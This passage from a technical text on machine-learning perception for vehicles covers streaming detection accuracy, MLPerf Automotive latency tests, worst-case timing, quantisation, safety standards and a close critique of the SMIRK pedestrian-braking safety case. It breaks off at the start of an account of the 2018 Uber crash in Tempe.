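L can be any score for single images, such as average precision. The program may skip frames, but it is still evaluated on them using its most recent output.

Li and colleagues applied the rule to 24 videos of city driving, recorded at 30 frames a second, in which annotators had drawn boxes around road users, traffic lights and stop signs. HTC, an accurate detector, took 0.7 seconds per image, so each output was 0.7 seconds old when it arrived and up to 1.4 seconds old before the next one replaced it. A car at 50 km/h travels 10 to 19 metres in that time. HTC's average precision fell from 38.0 in the usual offline test to 6.2 under the rule.

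| Detector and additions | Time per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HTC, offline test | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| HTC | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, images at a fifth of full scale | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half scale | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| with scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| with scheduling, tracking and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| the same at three-quarter scale | 93 ms | 17.8 |
| the same approach with unlimited processors | | 20.3 |

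(All values except the first are streaming scores.)

A common rule for real-time systems is that a detector must finish each frame before the next arrives. RetinaNet met this rule, taking 31 ms per frame with a frame interval of 33 ms, but it scored no better than HTC because it missed too much on such small images. The best detector took longer than the frame interval. The deadline has to come from what the vehicle must do rather than from the camera's frame rate.

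The gain from scheduling came from making the processor wait. Mask R-CNN takes 1.7 frame intervals per image, so if it starts on frame 0, it finishes at time 1.7. The newest image is then frame 1, which is already 0.7 intervals old. If the program starts on frame 1 immediately, it finishes at time 3.4. If it waits 10 ms for frame 2, it finishes at time 3.7. The evaluator next reads the output when frame 4 arrives, so both results are in time, but the result from waiting uses a newer image.

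Forecasting helped more. The software links boxes in successive outputs, estimates each object's motion with a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking from noisy measurements) and moves the boxes to where the objects should be now. This takes less than 2 ms on an ordinary processor. Across 80 combinations of detector, image size and computing model, scheduling and forecasting together raised the streaming score by 33% on average. But forecasting needs at least two sightings of an object, so it cannot help when a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van and the car has the least time to brake.

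In a simulation, Li and colleagues found that unlimited processors added only 2.5 points. More processors let the program start work on every frame, which raises throughput, but each frame takes as long as before. The simulation assigned a run time to each part of the program, and the same method can estimate the effect of a processor that doesn't exist yet. They also found that many published programs had favoured throughput over latency. Moving one pre-processing step from the main processor to the graphics processor saved 21 ms per image.

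Delay explains only part of the remaining gap between 20.3 and 38.0. The two scores come from different detectors, and Mask R-CNN scored only 30.6 in an offline test on the same collection. The streaming score also has the weaknesses of average precision, such as weighting a parked car as heavily as a cyclist in the vehicle's path. Delay lowers the score proportionally more for small objects, because a small shift is enough to eliminate the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. HTC kept about a seventh of its score on large objects and a twentieth on small ones, many of which are far away and matter less for braking. Because the experiment used recorded video, it does not show that a better streaming score means fewer collisions.

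### The best tracker for each second

Sela and colleagues extended the rule to tracking by calculating MOTA in the same way. EfficientDet-D4, a medium-sized model, had the best streaming score, at 26.7, compared with 32.1 offline. Someone choosing by offline score would have picked the largest model, which scored only 16.2 in streaming.

They then cut the videos into one-second segments and found that the best model changed from one segment to the next. A large model did better, despite its delay, in difficult but still scenes, such as cars waiting at an intersection in sun glare, while a small one did better in easy scenes with rapid movement, such as a turn. On held-out data from Waymo's public driving dataset, the best single configuration had a streaming MOTA of 25.1, and choosing the best one for each second with hindsight would have given 31.2. Their program Octopus chooses in advance,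 using features such as the speed of the boxes, the number of objects and the time of day. It improved the score by 7.4%, which is just under two of the six points that perfect choices would have added.

That gain is modest and requires considerable extra verification, because the engineer would have to check the miss rate and latency distribution of each model the component switches among, as well as the switching itself. The more useful finding is that a streaming score, like accuracy in fog, depends on the mix of scenes in the test, so a model chosen on slow city traffic may be too slow on a fast road.

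### MLPerf Automotive

Streaming accuracy measures the software and the processor together. A carmaker buying a processor wants to compare hardware running the same model. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons and the Autonomous Vehicle Computing Consortium built for this purpose. The first version, v0.5, covers three models: SSD, which draws boxes around objects; DeepLabv3+, which labels every pixel; and BEVFormer-tiny, which locates objects in three dimensions from six camera images at once.

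The benchmark has two scenarios. In the single-stream scenario, the test program sends an image, waits for the answer and immediately sends the next. In the constant-stream scenario, it sends images at a fixed rate of 12 a second for BEVFormer-tiny and 15 a second for the other two. In both, the benchmark reports the 99.9% tail latency.

For an earlier automotive test, MLCommons had judged single stream the closest of its existing scenarios to a car whose sensors deliver frames at a fixed rate. But the fixed rate matters a lot when a run is slow. In the invented component above, a 400 ms run in the single-stream scenario affects one image. At 15 images a second, more images arrive during that run. If they queue, the second image's result comes 383 ms after the image arrives, the third's after 367 ms, and so on. The component catches up by only 17 ms per image, so 18 images in a row miss the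 100 ms deadline. With two such runs in a thousand, about 3.6% of the images are late, instead of 0.2%. Software that discards old images would lose about five images per slow run and then recover. An engineer therefore needs to know the queueing rule as well as the latency of a single run.

Submitters may speed up a model by computing with less precise numbers, which can reduce its accuracy. The benchmark therefore requires submissions to keep at least 99.9% of the original model's accuracy for SSD and DeepLabv3+, and 99% for BEVFormer-tiny. The original SSD has a mean average precision of about 0.714, so a submission needs about 0.713. Shojaei and colleagues explain that published low-precision versions of BEVFormer had stayed above 99% but not reached 99.9%. The thresholds thus reflect what engineers can achieve without retraining. They are a sensible check on the conversion but don't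 show whether the original model was good enough for any vehicle.

Submitters also measure accuracy and latency in separate runs. An answer that takes 400 ms counts as late in one run and as correct in the other, and the results never combine the two. This works for comparing hardware, but it leaves out the loss that Li and colleagues measured.

Few results have been published so far. In the first round, in July 2025, two organisations made nine submissions, only one of which used the constant-stream scenario. All nine came from development systems rather than what the benchmark calls hardened systems, which meet the functional safety requirements for a production vehicle. Shojaei and colleagues say that compliance can take years, that safety features reduce performance somewhat, and that they plan to relax the category so that more systems qualify. As of June 2026, MLCommons' results page,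 *MLPerf Automotive*, listed v0.5 as the latest version available for all three models.

### Why the percentile stops at 99.9

Shojaei and colleagues say they chose 99.9% because each further decimal place needs more runs, and they wanted submitters to finish in about a day instead of weeks.

MLCommons requires 100,000 images for a constant-stream test. At the prescribed rates, this takes 1.9 hours each for SSD and DeepLabv3+ and 2.3 hours for BEVFormer-tiny, or about six hours in total. If each additional nine required ten times as many images, the tests would take two and a half days for 99.99% and 25 days for 99.999%.

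For the single-stream test the minimum is 6,636 images, a number that appears to come from a binomial calculation. Suppose one run in 1,000 takes longer than some time x. The chance that at most one of n runs does so is

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

and 6,636 is the smallest n for which this is below 1%. The second-slowest of 6,636 runs is therefore, with 99% confidence, at least as long as the true 99.9% latency. This is a sound statistical procedure, provided that the runs are independent and that the vehicle's workload resembles the test's.

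Requiring 99.9% of images to meet the deadline is lenient for a vehicle. At 15 images a second, one late image in 1,000 means one about every 67 seconds, or 54 an hour. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the strictest automotive safety level. If every late image were a dangerous failure, a component that only just met the 99.9% requirement would exceed that limit by a factor of more than five billion.

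Most late images are harmless because another arrives 67 ms later, but the risk depends on how the late images are grouped, as it does with misses. Pai's braking aid for aircraft, for example, confirms a No Entry sign after six detections in 12 images, and an image whose answer comes too late is equivalent to a missed sign. If one image in 1,000 is late and the late ones are scattered, a miss rate of 0.1 rises to 0.101, which hardly matters. The effect is larger if the processor occasionally stalls for 0.7 seconds and loses seven images in a row. For one image in 1,000 to be late, a stall must begin once in 7,000 images. Six starting positions put the entire stall inside a given sequence of 12 images, so the chance of losing the sign this way is 6 ÷ 7,000, or 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. This is more than four times the objective, even if the network never makes a mistake.

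The 99.9% latency doesn't distinguish these two cases, and it doesn't limit how slow the slowest runs can be. A component whose slowest thousandth of runs takes 110 ms can have the same 99.9% latency as one whose slowest thousandth takes three seconds. A timing criterion for a vehicle should therefore limit both the overall share of late images and the number that can occur in a row.

### Other programs on the same chip

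A latency percentile depends on the workload used to measure it, including the scenes in the images. Object detectors usually finish by removing duplicate boxes, and Shojaei and colleagues point out that this step takes longer when the scene contains more objects. Comparing every pair of boxes takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. The benchmark's synthetic images contain about 36 objects each, comparable to real datasets. But the sample library for SSD has only 128 images, so a single-stream test of minimum length repeats each one about 52 times. The library may well lack a scene that occurs once in 1,000 frames on the road, such as a crowd leaving a stadium.

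The workload also includes whatever else the processor is running. A car might run lane detection, traffic-light detection and several other models on one chip. In *DaDe*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by running up to three models at once on a graphics processor. They used the same kind of city videos as Li and colleagues, at 30 frames a second. The detector in the table, StreamYOLO, predicts where objects will be in the next frame.

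| Load on the processor | Mean delay | Longest delay | Streaming average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.5 ms | 69 ms | 36.7 |
| Medium | 40.1 ms | 87 ms | 29.1 |
| High | 63.0 ms | 121 ms | 25.7 |

The network and the videos were the same in all three rows. A deadline of 100 ms would have held in every measured run under low and medium load, but it failed under high load. An engineer who had tested only low and medium load might have called the deadline safe. Even under low load, the longest delay was about three times the mean.

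Heat has a similar effect, because processors slow down to prevent damage. Jo and colleagues report that their hardware ran at 70% of its normal speed at 90 °C and lost up to half its performance at 100 °C. At 70% speed, a mean delay of 63 ms would become 90 ms. A latency test in an air-conditioned laboratory is therefore weak evidence of the latency of a computer behind the dashboard of a car parked in the sun.

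Jo and colleagues' own detector, DaDe, adjusts to the delay. It adds the current pre-processing time to the duration of the last computation and uses the sum to set how many frames ahead it predicts. With a delay of 63 ms and a frame interval of 33 ms, it predicts two frames ahead instead of one. The adjustment raised the streaming score under high load from 25.7 to 27.2 and made no difference under low load. Because the estimate relies on the previous computation, the method should work better when a processor is slow for minutes than when there is a single sudden delay.

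### Bounding the slowest run

Engineers who need a worst-case execution time can try to calculate it or estimate it from measurements.

In static analysis, engineers calculate an upper bound on a program's execution time without running it. They list the paths that execution can follow through the compiled code and set a maximum number of repetitions for each loop. A model of the processor supplies the longest time for each block of instructions, including time spent waiting for data from memory. The bound is the total for the slowest path. If the code and the hardware model are both right, no run can exceed it.

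Neural networks are in one respect easy to analyse with this method, because most perform the same multiplications for every image, so there are few paths to compare and the loop counts are known. The removal of duplicate boxes is less regular, but a cap on the number of boxes limits the work. Memory is harder to analyse, because a layer's running time depends on whether its data is in the processor's fast memory. Suppose a network has 50 layers, each of which normally takes 1 ms but could take 3 ms if none of its data were in fast memory. Unless the analyst can rule out the slow case for some layers, the bound is 150 ms, which exceeds the 100 ms deadline even though a run might never take longer than 60 ms.

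In measurement-based analysis, engineers run the program on the real hardware with inputs chosen to be demanding, record the longest time and add a margin. For the invented component, a margin of 20% on 400 ms would give 480 ms. The 20% is based on experience with similar systems, not on the measurements. Some engineers instead fit a statistical distribution to the slowest runs and extrapolate it to very rare ones. The extrapolation assumes that future runs happen under the same conditions, so it fails in the situation that Jo and colleagues created, where another program starts on the same chip. Engineers could also count late images directly, but by the rule of three they would need three billion images without a late one to show with 95% confidence that at most one in a billion is late. At 15 images a second, that would take more than six years.

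Most large networks run on graphics processors, whose timing is difficult to establish by either analysis or measurement. Thousands of small computations compete for the same memory, and the delay of each depends on the order in which the requests arrive. Manufacturers publish few details of how the chip schedules its work, so an analyst can't build a reliable model of it. The driver software that starts each computation runs on another processor, which has its own delays. There are also far too many possible combinations of programs, memory contents and temperatures to cover by measurement.

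Real-time researchers have therefore mostly tried to make the system more predictable before analysing it. One approach reserves part of the graphics processor for the safety-critical model, so that other programs can't occupy that part, though they may still share the processor's memory. Another divides a large network into short pieces, so that an urgent task waits for at most one piece to finish. For small networks, researchers can generate sequential code for a simple processor, which existing static tools can analyse. This gives a guaranteed upper bound on execution time, but such processors are too slow for the large detectors that vehicles use.

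Ranjbar and colleagues list safety-aware partitioning of a shared graphics processor among the methods for dependable autonomous vehicles, but warn that large models may exceed their timing limits. Their encouraging examples are small models such as LATTE, a network that looks for intrusions in a car's internal message traffic. LATTE occupies 1.4 megabytes and has a measured latency of 193 microseconds, which is fast enough to check messages as they arrive but is not a worst-case bound. Ranjbar and colleagues add that always designing for the worst case is wasteful because the worst case rarely occurs, and they want systems that also adapt while running.

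For a large detector on a graphics processor, it is more realistic to design the system to tolerate some late answers. A late answer is easier to handle than a missed pedestrian in one way, because a simple timer can detect it. If the deadline passes without an answer, the controller can move the last known boxes forward at their estimated speed, and if several answers in a row are late, it can slow the car down. The timer and this fallback still need a proven worst-case execution time, but they are short programs that can run on a simple processor. The engineer then has to measure how often and for how long the fallback takes over while all the car's other programs are running on the same chip.

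## Integration in practice: interviews, standards and a documented braking system

Before a benchmarked network can control anything, engineers add several parts to it, including a fallback for late answers. They also connect a different camera, convert the network for the vehicle's processor, choose a cut-off for its confidence scores and often add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the network's inputs or outputs while it runs. Each step can invalidate earlier test results. Companies rarely publish this work, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that the team built in a simulator and released with its code, data and test results. SMIRK's monitor prevents needless braking, but it also makes the pedestrian-detection component miss many more pedestrians.

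### From network to component

| Step | What changes | Earlier result that no longer holds | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and pre-processing | resolution, lens, mounting height, cropping, rescaling | accuracy and robustness on the benchmark's images | both, on images from the real camera after the final pre-processing |
| Lower numerical precision | exact values of the parameters | individual answers, accuracy in rare conditions | comparison of answers before and after, image by image |
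| Compilation | order and type of calculations, speed | latency, agreement with the original network | the same comparison and the timing tests, on the target processor |
| Decision threshold | which boxes count as detections | mAP, which summarises all thresholds | misses and false alarms at the chosen threshold, on new data |
| Post-processing | several answers become one | error rates per image | error rates per encounter, on whole sequences |
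| Runtime monitor | the component rejects some answers | miss and false-alarm rates of the network alone | both rates with the monitor on, for each condition |
| Fallback | what the vehicle does after a rejected or late answer | any result that treats such answers as harmless | closed-loop tests in which the fallback takes over |

After a late change to one step, the steps that follow need to be tested again. For example, a new camera can shift the confidence scores, and the old threshold will then produce a different miss rate.

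### Rounding and changed answers

Training software usually stores each parameter of a network as a 32-bit number. Many processors work faster with 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values, so engineers round the parameters, a step they call quantisation. If the parameters of a layer lie between −1 and 1, the permitted values are about 0.0078 apart, and rounding shifts each parameter by up to 0.0039. Many of these shifts cancel out, so average accuracy may barely change, but the network can lose detections whose confidence is close to the threshold. SMIRK's confidence threshold for accepting a box as a pedestrian is 0.448. If rounding lowered a pedestrian's score from 0.451 to 0.446, SMIRK would miss that pedestrian.

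Average accuracy can completely hide such changes. In an invented test, a network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly both before and after quantisation, but 60 answers that were right become wrong and 60 that were wrong become right. If the new errors are all 12 images from each of five approaches to a No Entry sign, Pai's braking aid for aircraft will no longer confirm those five signs. An engineer can find the new errors by running both versions on the same images and comparing each answer.

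MLPerf Automotive, the hardware benchmark, checks only overall accuracy, so any number of individual answers can change as long as gains and losses balance. Overall accuracy can also fall, as it does in the low-precision versions of BEVFormer.

Compilation translates the network into instructions for the target processor. It can change the network's outputs even at full precision, because a compiler may reorder additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000, whereas 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Differences in a real network are normally far smaller, but the comparison should still use the compiled network on the target processor, where engineers have to repeat the timing tests anyway.

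### Ten interviews

Engineers comparing two versions of a network can use the original as a reference, but they have none when they first specify what the component should achieve. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they write such specifications. The participants included a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager, several developers and two academic researchers who had worked in industry. The companies in the study included a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm.

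Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the training data, or criteria for when the data is complete. One recalled an instruction to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Kuwajima and colleagues had proposed setting such proportions in the specification, but the interviews suggest this was not common practice.

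Five interviewees found that the safety standards their companies use lack suitable guidance on developing machine learning. A principal engineer explained that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, specifies how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable, but for software it specifies only a process to follow, not a failure rate. Pai faced the same gap in aviation when he assigned a failure probability to a neural network.

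Five also had difficulty defining metrics for runtime monitors, such as how high a confidence score must be to trust an answer. Four could examine only the inputs and outputs of their networks, in one case because the supplier refused to disclose the details. Engineers who integrate such a network have little evidence besides their own tests.

Monitors also have drawbacks. A test engineer said that a car has little computing power to spare for them and that the true-positive rate falls when a monitor must confirm each detection. Another developer objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and wanted the two together to provide safety.

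Heyn and colleagues chose participants for variety, so the counts don't show how common these problems are in the industry. Seven of the 15 quotations in the results come from the test engineer. But the interviews identify concrete difficulties, and SMIRK's published test data contain a clear example of a falling true-positive rate.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A network may fail to detect a pedestrian without malfunctioning, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are inadequate for their surroundings. According to Borg and colleagues' summary of ISO 21448, developers test the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable.

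AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies to machine-learning components. Its six stages produce 34 documents that together form a safety case, which is a structured argument that the component is safe enough for its purpose. Developers derive the component's requirements from those of the system, specify the data, and train and test the model. They then verify the model on data that had no influence on training. Finally, they integrate it and check the system's safety requirements again in the intended operating conditions, so a good result on the trained model alone can't complete the safety case.

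Neither text gives developers a method for calculating the required accuracy. Borg and colleagues say each organisation must work out for itself how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024 to extend the two car standards to artificial intelligence, also leaves developers to set the target values.

Aviation guidance is more explicit about conversion. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft. It asks applicants to show that conversion has not harmed the properties they already verified, to assess the differences between the training computer and the target platform, and to verify the inference model too. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE began work in 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint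 standard for machine learning in aviation. The concept paper still requires applicants to choose and justify their own performance metrics, and a calculation like Pai's is one way to set values for them.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws.

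### SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK runs on a simulated Audi A4 with a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network with 7.5 million parameters searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether this part of the image resembles the training data. A few rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

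SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line.

In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. Failing to detect a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, or emergency braking without a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it.

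The team used these hazards to set the following limits for the component. The results come from tests that a separate group of engineers ran on verification data the developers had not used.

| Functional criterion | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
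| False alarms within 80 m | at most 0.1 per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% of runs | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst | |

The timing criterion is ten images a second, which allows 100 ms for each image. The slowest run in the system tests took 51.6 ms, but the tests did not use a vehicle's processor.

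Four robustness criteria, none with its own numerical target, apply within 50 metres. The component must work in all situations within the operational design domain and must detect pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size or appearance.

### Where the numbers came from

Borg and colleagues took the 93% requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and drew on an earlier paper for the limits on misses and false alarms. They checked that SMIRK could meet these values and that it worked in system tests, but they did not derive the values from a tolerable probability of harm.

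The way the limits are calculated also makes them hard to interpret. The first applies to correct detections as a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian, in which no correct detection is possible. Of the 158,066 images within 80 metres, 152,186 show a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score 96.3%. If more than 7% of the images had shown no pedestrian, even a perfect detector would have failed to meet the limit. The network's actual recall was 99.9% without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

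The false-alarm limit has the opposite problem. Because few images lack a pedestrian, a network could stay within the limit while reporting a pedestrian in about 2.7% of the images without one. SMIRK brakes after a single accepted detection, and at ten images a second it can examine a harmless object up to 40 times in the last four seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be 1 − 0.973⁴⁰, or about two in three. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

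The limit on runs of misses matters most for braking, and the published article gives two different values for it. The requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results table allows 3%. With the monitor on, 2.3% of the sequences contained two or more misses, so the component meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement.

These sequences also show how much errors cluster, a measurement Pai's derivation lacked. The network alone missed 210 of the 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more misses. The measured share was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high. Multiplying the miss rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often misses occur together, even in a simulator with perfect weather.

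### Training on three people

Borg and colleagues generated all the images in the simulator. They used eight human figures, including casually dressed adults, a child and a road worker. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scripted scenes that differed in speed, direction and distance, while the car stood still. In another 100 scenes, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road.

The team divided the figures among the datasets so that no figure appeared in more than one. The development data contained two men, a woman and the cylinder. The verification data contained a businesswoman, the child, the road worker, the cube and the pyramid. Testing on new figures is stricter than splitting similar images at random. The test has 208,884 images, but they come from only 1,888 scripted scenes, so its effective size is smaller.

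The team set the network's threshold so that false alarms on the development data stayed within the limit of 0.1 per 100 images. On the two later datasets, which contained unfamiliar shapes (cones, spheres and pyramids), the rate rose to 0.42 and 0.21. The threshold was too low for these shapes, so the network alone failed this criterion.

The monitor was meant to solve this problem. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because its training images show pedestrians, it should reconstruct pedestrians well and other objects badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole camera image, the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. It worked best when they cropped the image to the detected box and stretched the crop to a standard shape. Even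 then it was unreliable for objects closer than ten metres, so they switched it off at that range.

On the verification data, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid and cut the false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23. Most of those 23 would not count as ghost braking, because they were detections of distant children whose bounding boxes fitted too poorly to be scored as correct.

### The road worker

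The monitor also rejected people, raising misses within 50 metres from 165 images to 2,927, or nine new misses for each false alarm it removed. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is still below the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

In the results by group, the monitor's rejections added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for men. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, so he accounts for 92% of the new misses. All the new misses occurred within 50 metres. Every figure walked through the same scenes, so about 29,000 images should show the road worker at that distance. The component then missed him in almost 9% of them, above the 7% limit.

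The article examines children separately, as the most difficult group, and reports that the component missed them in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. With the monitor on, however, the road worker is a harder case than children. The component must find pedestrians regardless of their appearance, so it should meet the limit for him too.

The monitor's training data contained no road worker, and he probably looked less like the training figures than the woman or the child did. If so, the monitor met its requirement to reject anything that did not resemble the training data. But an unfamiliar object can still be a pedestrian. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe the same problem with a detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. They warn that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar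 ones dangerous, so they want evaluators to judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong answers.

SMIRK could make the rejections worse because it treats an object as an anomaly once the monitor has rejected it, whatever later images show. A brief error about a pedestrian can therefore last for the whole encounter. Pai's braking aid, by contrast, can miss a sign in several images and still confirm it. Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's rule because only one object appears in each scene. The rule helps against cones, which might otherwise pass the monitor in one image out of many.

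Even without the monitor, the network missed pedestrians at the edge of the picture in 165 of 1,031 images. The component with the monitor missed them in 226, or 22%. Borg and colleagues list this as a known weakness, since detectors in general have trouble with partly hidden people. The camera's angle of view is 45 degrees, so a person standing five metres to the side leaves the picture when the car is 12 metres away. Someone who steps out at that distance may first appear at the edge.

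### When a monitor should stop the car

Other projects use the same signal to trigger braking instead of preventing it. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), researchers equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with a monitor that triggers an emergency stop when a camera image looks abnormal. In one test, a person lay on the road in front of the car, the monitor flagged the scene, and the car stopped. SMIRK's monitor would have prevented braking if it had flagged the person as unfamiliar, although people lying on the road are outside SMIRK's operational design domain.

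The Volkswagen's monitor also recorded the scene for further development. In the second iteration, the monitor no longer flagged the person or triggered a stop, because the scene had become familiar. This is correct by the usual measure of anomaly detection, but the car now relies on the rest of the system to brake for the person.

A count of detected anomalies, or even of detected errors, is therefore not enough to choose a monitor. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors, five of which would lead to a collision, and the car stops whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Monitor A catches 90 errors but none of those five. Monitor B catches only 20, including all five. Monitor A has the better detection rate, yet it prevents no collisions and stops the car needlessly 90 times. Monitor B prevents all five collisions and stops the car needlessly 15 times.

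*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures how much safety a monitor adds and how much driving it prevents, using a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The safety return falls by one for every frame in which the car is colliding with a pedestrian. The mission return increases as the car drives and stops increasing after an emergency stop. An evaluator compares each return with and without the monitor. The experiment assumes that the car stops instantly, from one frame to the next, so it overstates what a late alarm can achieve.

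A separate measure is necessary partly because engineers can't easily translate the safety objective into a rule for the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest object that a laser detects, and stop the robot in time. A car's emergency brake can't use such a simple rule, because it would stop the car for every object, including moving vehicles for which slowing slightly is enough. The monitor needs a camera and another model to distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, and that model can also be wrong.

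The system-level measure has to cover whole encounters. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) calculates the risk of a simulated emergency braking system from the error rates of its monitor and its controller, assuming that their results are independent over time. According to the paper, this assumption would not hold in practice, because successive images are alike and each braking action affects later ones. SMIRK's rule of permanent rejection would also violate it by design.

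### Seventy-six simulated encounters

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete braking system in closed loop. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, position, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 of these, intended to cover every pair of values. In 13 more tests, a shape was on a collision course with the car. They then repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

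SMIRK passed every test. In the 25 original tests with pedestrians, it began to brake at the first possible moment, and it never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25, but these counted as passes because the criterion was only that SMIRK starts to brake.

In one of these collisions, the car was travelling at 11 metres per second, the pedestrian was 15 metres away, and braking reduced the impact speed to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. The short distance doesn't explain why the car barely slowed, because braking only as hard as in the first case would have reduced its speed by more than 4 metres per second before impact. Something between the braking command and the wheels may not have worked as intended, and a pass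 criterion based on impact speed would have prompted the team to investigate.

The tests were also too few to reveal the problem with the road worker. He appears in four of the 25 pedestrian tests, or eight with the repetitions. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would pass all eight almost half the time. By the rule of three, 50 pedestrian tests without a failure to brake are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, but only if the tests were a random sample of real encounters. By the same rule, the 26 tests with shapes are compatible with ghost braking for up to about one harmless object in nine.

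### What the simulator left open

The training and test images come from the same simulator, and little varied in them besides the clouds and what the scripts changed. Borg and colleagues say that this particularly limits the evidence on ghost braking, because a simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it. The team tested whether the monitor rejected five geometric shapes, but did not test it on the deer, mailboxes, bushes and shadows found on a real rural road.

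The radar was simplified too, with one signal for all human figures and another for all shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the results of the system tests. *PCICF* (2025) adds that scenes with a single pedestrian don't represent inner-city junctions, and extends the dataset to groups of up to three people. These scenes are outside SMIRK's operational design domain, so leaving them out reflects the safety case's narrow scope more than a fault in it.

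Other parts of the argument are assumptions. The Swedish research institute RISE, which maintains the software, states that the project assumes compliance with ISO 26262 and provides no safety assurance for external tools. RISE also forbids the use of SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is written in Python, which Borg and colleagues consider unsuitable for a production car, so a carmaker would have to rewrite it, probably for a different processor. The carmaker would then have to repeat the comparison of answers and the timing tests.

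Borg and colleagues claim to have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that SMIRK's machine-learning component is safe within its operational design domain. The road worker's results and the two limits for runs of misses count against that claim, even inside the simulator. But anyone can find these problems because the team published its requirements and detailed results, which few manufacturers do. Retraining the monitor with more varied figures and giving each group its own limit could fix most of them.

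Borg and colleagues recommend porting SMIRK to other simulators. In an earlier study, members of the team ran very similar braking scenarios in two industrial simulators and got considerably different results. A second simulator would therefore be a cheap way to find out which of SMIRK's results depend on the current one, before anyone pays for closed-track tests with a real car and a dummy.

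## What deployed systems have shown

Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK, their pedestrian braking system, only in a simulator, whereas Uber tested a complete driving system on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had registered before the impact, and found that it had detected her in good time.

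### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with one operator behind the wheel while Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

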